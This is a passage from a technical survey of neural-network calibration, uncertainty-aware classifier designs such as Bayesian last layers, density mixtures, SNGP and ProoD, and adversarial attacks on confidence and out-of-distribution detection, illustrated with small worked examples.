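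This probably works because the unrelated pictures lead to a higher temperature. But calibration on ordinary images often gets worse, as one would expect when a single temperature has to suit both kinds of input. For averages of several models, the extra pictures often made calibration worse on the changed data too. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated throughout, and a separate test indicated that this was due to the pretraining and not to their size.

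Scaling can also remove underconfidence that would have been useful later. Distortion usually makes a network overconfident, and initial underconfidence helps offset this. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling removed EVA's underconfidence, and under the strongest distortions of ImageNet its ECE was 3.4 percentage points higher with scaling than without. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that scaling made almost no difference to a model for satellite images under moderately heavy cloud, because the temperature had been fitted only to clear images. The model's ECE was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after.

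### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also change a network's confidence by altering the input. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) defines such an attack as one that must leave the predicted label the same. For example, suppose the classifier with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 gives an image a score of 2 for "7", which corresponds to a confidence of 88%. Changing every pixel by at most 0.02 can move the score by up to 1.57 in either direction. The attacker can therefore choose any confidence between 61% and 97% while the label stays "7".

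Lowering the confidence of correct predictions could send a human reviewer too many easy cases, and raising the confidence of wrong ones could keep them from being reviewed at all. Checking only whether labels changed would miss both problems.

Most methods that guarantee a network's behaviour under attack cover only the predicted label. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, show that attacks can seriously damage calibration. For input changes up to a given size, they derive an upper limit on the Brier score and an approximate one on the ECE. They also train networks on such attacks, which can improve calibration.

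*CalCErt* (2026) limits the calibration error that each confidence bin can have under attack in medical image classification. It estimates how steeply the confidence can change near each image, multiplies this by the size of the attack, and combines the result with the measured calibration error and an allowance for the limited number of test images. For the 784-weight classifier, the confidence changes by at most 0.7 per unit of distance, so an attack of size 0.1 can move it by at most 7 percentage points. If a bin has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, an attack of this size that doesn't change the labels can widen the gap from 5 to at most 12 points, before the allowance for sampling.

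The steepness is harder to determine in a large network, and underestimating it would make the limit too low. The limits also apply only to small changes around images from the test distribution. In the two-unit network, a certificate for the area around (2, 0) would not cover the join at (0, 13.5).

### What an operator can expect

Suppose a hospital uses a calibrated network to sort scans and sends every scan with confidence below 90% to a doctor. If the network accepts 10,000 scans with an average confidence of 97%, the hospital should expect about 300 errors among them. This estimate holds as long as the patients, scanners and procedures resemble those that supplied the held-out scans. The hospital can use such estimates to decide how many doctors it needs and what threshold to set.

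Calibration does not guarantee that errors are spread evenly across groups of patients. Among 1,000 scans with a confidence of 95%, the network could be right about 891 of 900 scans from one group and only 59 of 100 from another, and its overall accuracy would still be 95%. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group if it can.

Better calibration is also not always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two residual networks for use in a system that can decline to answer. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the other but an ECE 0.9 points higher. This more accurate network had the lower total penalty even when the system declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

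If the hospital buys a new scanner, it can't rely on the estimate of 300 errors until someone checks the calibration again on labelled scans from the new machine. A scan of the wrong part of the body has no correct label on the network's list, so even perfect calibration on ordinary scans doesn't limit the network's confidence on it. The 90% threshold would catch this scan only if the confidence happened to fall below it. To catch such scans reliably, the hospital needs a separate test of whether a scan resembles the training data, or a classifier whose confidence depends on that resemblance.

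## Uncertainty-aware classifiers: Bayesian layers, density models and an extra class

Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so it assigns the same confidence to an unfamiliar input as to a familiar one with the same logits. Other methods change the classifier so that its confidence also depends on how closely an input resembles the training data.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, derive what such a classifier should predict. They assume that the true label of an unfamiliar input could be anything and look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. With two classes, a prediction of 90% and 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 if the unlikely class turns out to be right, while 50% and 50% always scores 0.25. With K classes, the safest prediction is 1/K for each. For an input x that may or may not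 be familiar, the best prediction is

p(y|x) = P(familiar|x) · p(y|x, familiar) + (1 − P(familiar|x)) · 1/K

The worst-case assumption can be too cautious. For example, a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a network trained on other trucks, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog".

### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight, even if many other values would fit the data equally well. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions they produce. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that for two classes, doing this in just the last layer is enough to keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the data.

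Let φ be the list of values in the last hidden layer. If the output weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. The averaged probability is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far along a ray from the origin, φ grows in proportion to the distance. The mean and standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate, so z levels off. In the limit, |z| is at most ‖μ‖/√(πs²/8), where s² is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

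A Laplace approximation can provide Σ without retraining. It uses the trained weights as the mean and gives high variance to combinations of weights that can change with little effect on the training loss. z has the same sign as μ·φ, so the predicted labels stay the same.

The limit can still be high. Suppose the two output weights of the two-unit network are independent, each with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The confidence in blue is 98.9% at both (0, 20) and (0, 1000), but only 89% at the real blue example (2, 0). At (2, 0) the hidden values are 1 and −0.3, which partly cancel in the output's mean but not in its variance. With a standard deviation of 100, the confidence falls to 61% at (0, 1000) and 55% at (2, 0).

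Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes. They multiplied images of random noise by 100 and measured average confidence.

| Classes from | Test images, plain | Test images, Bayesian | Scaled noise, plain | Scaled noise, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
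| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Confidence on the noise fell to about 50% on three of the four datasets, but confidence on ordinary test images fell too. The researchers had used noise images to choose the spread of the weights, so this was a favourable test.

The theorem covers only two-class problems. When the noise was multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% with all ten CIFAR-10 classes but stayed at 99.9% with all ten MNIST digits. Making every layer Bayesian lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 151 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

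### A density mixture

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, estimate P(familiar|x) directly. They fit one density to the training images, p(x|in), and another to a large collection of unrelated images, p(x|out). The prediction is

p(y|x) = [p(x|in) · p(y|x, in) + (λ/K) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

where p(y|x, in) is the network's softmax output and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, bell-shaped bumps like those of a radial basis function network. Every Gaussian in the second density is wider than every one in the first, so p(x|in) fades faster with distance. Far from the data the second density dominates, and each class probability tends to 1/K. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K.

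For the two-unit network, let p(x|in) be an equal mixture of three Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5, one at the centre of each rectangle. Let p(x|out) be a single Gaussian at (0, 0) with standard deviation 10, and let λ = 1.

| | (2, 0) | (0, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| p(x\|in) | 0.129 | about 10⁻³⁴⁸ |
| p(x\|out) | 0.00156 | 0.000215 |
| Weight on the network's prediction | 98.8% | practically 0 |
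| Confidence in blue | 99.4% | 50% |

The real blue example keeps its high confidence, while confidence at (0, 20), far above the data, falls to just above 50%. That point is still labelled blue, because the mixture pulls both probabilities towards 50% without changing their order. The method therefore has an effect only if an operator rejects low-confidence inputs.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball around an input, using the highest value p(x|in) could have in the ball and the lowest value p(x|out) could have there. In a ball of radius 17 around (0, 20), the confidence is at most 50.2%.

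Meinke and Hein compared their mixture with other methods on 200 noise images for each of five datasets. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which the mixture guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/K. They then searched the ball for an image on which a classifier was more confident than on a typical test image. The search always succeeded against a plain network and never against the mixture. The comparison favours the mixture because its guarantee determined the size of the balls.

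### An extra class

The third design adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. With an ordinary extra class, the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies, and one of the original classes may win far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* therefore gives the extra class a logit that uses the squares of the hidden values:

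z(K+1) = w₁φ₁² + w₂φ₂² + … + b, with every w positive

The original logits grow at most in proportion to the hidden values, while the extra logit grows with the squares of those values. The paper proves that no original class's probability can tend to 1 along a ray. In a ReLU network, under a mild condition, the extra class's probability tends to 1 in almost every direction.

In the two-unit network, the extra logit could be 4(h₁² + h₂²) − 5. It stays below the correct logit on all the training data and overtakes the blue logit on the line x₁ = 0 at a height of about 61. At (0, 20) it is only 3, while the blue logit is 40. Other positive weights would not help, because the hidden values at the real blue points (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are larger on average than those at (0, 20), so any such logit that is the largest at (0, 20) is also the largest at one of these two points.

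The table gives the confidence of the three versions of the two-unit network, with a standard deviation of 10 for the Bayesian weights.

| Input | Plain | Bayesian layer | Density mixture | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), red data | 98% | 95% | 98% | 97.5% |
| (2, 0), blue data | almost 100% | 89% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| (0, 13.5), the join | almost 100% | 98.7% | 50% | almost 100% |
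| (0, 20) | almost 100% | 98.9% | 50% | almost 100% |
| (0, 1000) | almost 100% | 98.9% | 50% | extra class wins |

The researchers trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. They set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. On all five datasets, a plain network accepted at least 99.4% of noise images scaled by 10,000, while the network with the squared logit accepted none. The next table gives the average share accepted over six sets of ordinary unfamiliar images. The last column is for a method that fits Gaussians to the hidden values of a plain network.

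| Trained on | Plain | Ordinary extra class | Squared logit | Gaussians on hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 47.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 35.1% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 66.0% |

The two kinds of extra class perform about equally well here, so the improvement on realistic images comes mainly from training on unrelated images. Squaring the hidden values helps far from the data, where the ordinary extra class was unreliable. The Gaussians also rejected all the scaled noise, but when trained on MNIST they accepted more of the ordinary unfamiliar images than the plain network did. Rejecting inputs far from the data is therefore little evidence that a method will reject unfamiliar inputs closer to it.

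### Which designs can cut a join?

The join at (0, 13.5) remains with either the Bayesian layer or the extra class, because the proof of the connectedness theorem requires only that the winning set in the last hidden layer be convex and open.

With a Bayesian layer, the confidence in blue exceeds a given threshold above 50% where μ·φ is greater than some positive constant times √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ). The left side is linear in φ and the right side is convex, so the set of such φ is convex. With the extra class, the squared logit adds one more convex term to the formula for 1/pⱼ, so the set is still convex. The rest of the proof applies unchanged.

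Under either design, a narrow network that meets the theorem's three conditions therefore still has a path between any two blue inputs along which the confidence never falls below that of the less confident endpoint. Nguyen and colleagues argued that a background class would make extra width even more necessary, and the squared logit does not remove that need.

This argument does not apply to the density mixture, because the mixture's weight depends on the input itself and not only on the last hidden layer. In the example, every blue path between the rectangles has to cross the line x₁ = 0 above a height of 10, where the mixture's confidence is practically 50%. All of these paths therefore fall below any confidence threshold clearly above 50% at that crossing, even though the underlying network is narrow.

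### Distance-aware features

Modelling the density of images is difficult, so the fourth design measures distance in the last hidden layer instead. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced this method, called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model in which the similarity of two inputs with hidden values h and h′ is

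k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

The logit's variance is small for inputs similar to training examples and rises towards a maximum as the similarity decreases. To save computation, SNGP approximates the similarity with a layer of cosines that have fixed random weights. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logits stay within a fixed limit however far the input is from the training data. SNGP needs only one pass through the network per input.

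Distance in the hidden layer is useful only if it reflects distance between inputs. In the two-unit network, the join at (0, 13.5) is a distance of 13 from the nearest example in the input space, but only about 0.6 from that example in the hidden layer. Their similarity is 0.82, so a Gaussian process on the hidden values would treat the join as fairly close to the training data.

SNGP therefore also limits how strongly each residual layer can change its input. If a layer computes x + g(x), and g changes by at most α < 1 per unit of distance, then n such layers multiply the distance between two inputs by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For ten layers with α = 0.5, the factor lies between about 0.001 and 58. The limit stops different inputs from merging but does not preserve distance closely.

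The proof also requires the hidden layers to have the same dimension as the input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most networks reduce the dimension, which makes strict distance preservation impossible, but they think it would probably be undesirable anyway. Narrowness is therefore a direct cause of failures in distance awareness. The first layer of the 200-unit digit network discards at least 584 input directions, and no output layer can recover distances along them.

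Liu and colleagues report that SNGP was consistently better calibrated than other single-network methods and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But they had to relax the limit on the residual layers, because a strict limit makes a network too inflexible to learn well.

### Deep ensembles

Researchers often use a deep ensemble as a baseline. It averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained from different starting weights. Averaging can remove a connection between two parts of a class's region if the networks place that connection differently. Suppose a second two-unit network has a weight of −0.1 on x₂ instead of 0.1. It labels all three rectangles correctly but connects the blue parts below the red data instead of above. No point on the line x₁ = 0 is blue for both networks, so the average confidence in blue there never rises noticeably above 50%.

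In the noise test by Meinke and Hein, however, the search succeeded against ensembles of five networks every time, on all five datasets. On unaltered images, the ensemble was only slightly better than a single network at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The ensemble gave a random CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 image 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the single network.

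### The altered 1 on the digit path

In the rotated-digit experiment, the image that matters to an attacker is the nearly upright 1 in the middle of the path, which belongs to the red class but gets the label "blue". It lies close to real upright 1s in the training data, so it is not far from the data by any measure these designs use.

The density mixture has no useful guarantee there, because p(x|in) covers the training images of all classes together. An input close to red examples therefore gets a high density even if the network labels it blue. The plain two-unit network labels the point (1.3, 0) blue with 80% confidence, although the point is 0.3 from the nearest red example and 0.7 from the nearest blue one. The mixture lowers this confidence only to 78%.

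Meinke and Hein replace ordinary pixel distance with one in which directions where the training images hardly vary can count up to 1,000 times as much as the direction where they vary most. An attack that brightened the corner pixels might therefore stand out, but an attacker could leave those pixels alone. Tests on unfamiliar images suggest that small changes are enough to fool the mixture. Bitterwolf and colleagues changed each pixel of handwritten letters by up to 0.3. The mixture was more confident on a digit than on a letter 92.9% of the time before the attack but only 3.1% of the time afterwards, compared with 31.4% for a plain network after the attack.

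A density model might still cut the digit path elsewhere. The blended images halfway along each segment may be far enough from real ones to lower the classifier's confidence. This would separate the altered 1 from the other blue images without reducing the classifier's confidence on the altered 1.

The Bayesian layer doesn't change the altered image's label, and if the classifier stays confident at both endpoints, it also stays confident along some path between them. The classifier assigns the altered 1 to the extra class only if that class's training images or the size of the hidden values distinguish it. SNGP limits how fast the hidden values change, which makes it harder for a small alteration to have a large effect, but the altered 1 also remains close to familiar examples. None of the four designs is guaranteed to detect this image.

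### Certified detection of unfamiliar images

A guarantee that applies far from the training data doesn't cover a photograph of a chimpanzee given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Certified detection covers such images by limiting the classifier's confidence in a small ball around each one. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute this limit by interval bound propagation. They start with a range for each pixel and calculate lower and upper limits on each unit's value, layer by layer. For an upper limit, they multiply positive weights by the previous layer's upper limits and negative weights by its lower limits.

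These limits can be loose. Suppose both coordinates of (0, 20) in the two-unit network may change by up to 0.5. The input to each hidden unit then lies between 0.45 and 1.55, which gives a blue logit between 18 and 62. The true range is 38 to 42, because an increase in x₁ raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount. Interval bound propagation does not account for this connection. The limits get looser with depth, so the method works best with shallow networks.

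Their training method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), lowers these limits on unrelated images. On CIFAR-10 it hardly affected accuracy compared with a plain network of the same design, but it made the network worse at detecting unaltered unfamiliar images. With the guarantee applied to all the unrelated training images, a CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a CIFAR-100 image only 70.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the plain network. Some of these training images showed CIFAR-10 classes, so lowering confidence on them also lowered it on familiar images. Applying the guarantee to only the easiest 80% raised the figure to 85.6%.

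On MNIST, full GOOD training distinguished digits from letters 99.0% of the time when the images were unaltered. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the guaranteed rate was only 3.3%. Low confidence on unaltered letters therefore did not come with a strong guarantee of low confidence on altered ones.

Meinke and colleagues avoid the restriction to shallow classifiers by training a small, separate network to estimate P(familiar|x). An ordinary deep classifier supplies the class probabilities, and the first formula in this discussion combines the two. If P(familiar|x) is at most q throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most

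1/K + q(K − 1)/K

With ten classes and q = 0.5, this is 55%, however confident the deep classifier is. The small network's last hidden layer uses ReLUs, and its output weights are all negative. Unless all these ReLUs stay constant along a ray, their growth drives P(familiar|x) to zero. This design, called ProoD, therefore also has a guarantee far from the data.

The table compares methods for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The last three columns show how often a method gives a CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a house number when an attacker can change each colour value of the house number by up to 0.01. Outlier exposure trains a network to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images, and ATOM is an earlier defence that trains on difficult examples of such images.

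| Method | Accuracy | Unaltered | After attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. This range is narrow for ProoD, so a better attack could lower the result only slightly. ProoD loses almost no accuracy, but its guarantee of 53.3% is only slightly better than guessing. Its guarantees were between 9% and about 23% with CIFAR-100 as the training set, and between 53% and 67% for a classifier of ImageNet animals.

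The methods also perform worse at a practical threshold than these averages suggest. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time could give a useful guarantee on how many altered unfamiliar images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Both guarantees also exclude the altered 1, which starts as a familiar image. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks on familiar images, because making a classifier resist them usually lowers accuracy. However, ProoD can use an adversarially trained classifier instead of an ordinary one.

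### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Early studies often attacked only the predicted label and then checked whether uncertainty rose. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found Bayesian networks much more robust than an ordinary one. But they computed the attacks on the ordinary network, so the result shows only that those attacks transferred poorly to the Bayesian ones.

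Theory also gave reason to hope that Bayesian networks would be robust to adversarial examples. If these examples lie off the data manifold, networks that agree on the data might disagree about them, and a Bayesian average would then be uncertain. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence and found that coding errors explained earlier reports of robustness, and that the effect disappeared when the errors were corrected.

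They then trained Bayesian networks in several ways, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method for small networks, and attacked the averaged prediction directly. Simple attacks made the networks assign wrong labels, and also evaded adversarial-example detection even when they targeted only accuracy. In a third test, the attacks made the networks reject familiar images as unfamiliar.

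*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that uncertainty can still rise under a standard attack. Its classifier of landmine images averages predictions over repeated runs, with units randomly switched off in each. One possible reason for the rise is that an attack may only just cross the decision boundary. In the classifier with 784 weights of ±0.1, changing each pixel by 0.03 flips the label, but confidence in the wrong label is only 59%. A change of 0.06 raises this to 94%, so a detector that catches the first image could miss the second.

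Recent tests that target uncertainty directly are less encouraging. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that alter images to manipulate the entropy of a Bayesian digit classifier's predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Even small changes severely undermined the classifier's ability to tell digits from notMNIST, a set of images of letters. The classifier used variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights, so the result does not directly test the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues. But an attacker who has the weights can also calculate how that method's confidence changes with the input, and adjust the input to raise it.

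Large pretrained models have the same weakness. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked the image-text model CLIP by changing each colour value by at most one grey level. On most of 16 datasets, the model became more confident as it made more errors. The paper proposes adversarial training that also corrects the overall strength of the evidence for the classes, and reports that this largely restored higher uncertainty on attacked images.

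*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) proposes a Bayesian defence that stayed reliable on MNIST under attacks on entropy. An adversarially trained network resisted standard attacks but did poorly under these. Success on MNIST is weak evidence that the defence would work on photographs. Feng and colleagues note that many defences have worked on digits and failed elsewhere.

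A classifier can also output a set of labels instead of a single confidence. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the true label with a fixed probability, such as 90%, if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker violates this condition and can make the set miss the true label or grow too large to be useful. Adversarial training may help, but it also produces larger sets for unaltered images.

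A separate detector can work well against attacks that try to change the predicted label. *USAD* (2026) combines statistical tests with uncertainty estimates. At the smallest attack size it tested, it detected 75% of attacks by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but only 20% of those by the basic iterative method. At three times that size, it detected all of the AutoAttack attacks and 96% of the basic iterative ones, compared with 77% and 31% for an earlier detector. These results are for standard attacks, and an attacker who also tries to avoid the detector could succeed more often.

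Feng and colleagues cite a proof that anyone with a reliable detector of adversarial examples could, in principle, use it to build a robust but inefficient classifier. Claims of near-perfect detection therefore need evidence as strong as that needed for claims of near-perfect robustness.

### The designs compared

| Design | Far from the data | Close to the data | Against an attacker who knows the design |
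|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Low confidence only where the networks disagree | No guarantee | Attack succeeded on every noise image tested |
| Bayesian last layer | Limit below 1 for two classes, but possibly high | Labels unchanged; joins in certain narrow networks remain | No guarantee; attacks defeated other Bayesian networks |
| Density mixture | Confidence tends to 1/K | No useful guarantee near training images | Resists attacks in certified balls around noise; fails on altered letters |
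| Extra class with squared logit | Extra class wins in almost every direction of a ReLU network | Rejects many unaltered unfamiliar images; joins in certain narrow networks remain | No guarantee |
| SNGP | Logits stay bounded; uncertainty depends on how well the features preserve distance | Can miss changes that the features discard | No guarantee |
| GOOD | No guarantee | Limits confidence around unfamiliar images, not altered familiar ones | Guarantee holds in small balls, at some cost in clean detection |
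| ProoD | Confidence tends to 1/K under a mild condition | Same coverage as GOOD | Guarantee holds in small balls but is often weak; almost no loss of accuracy |
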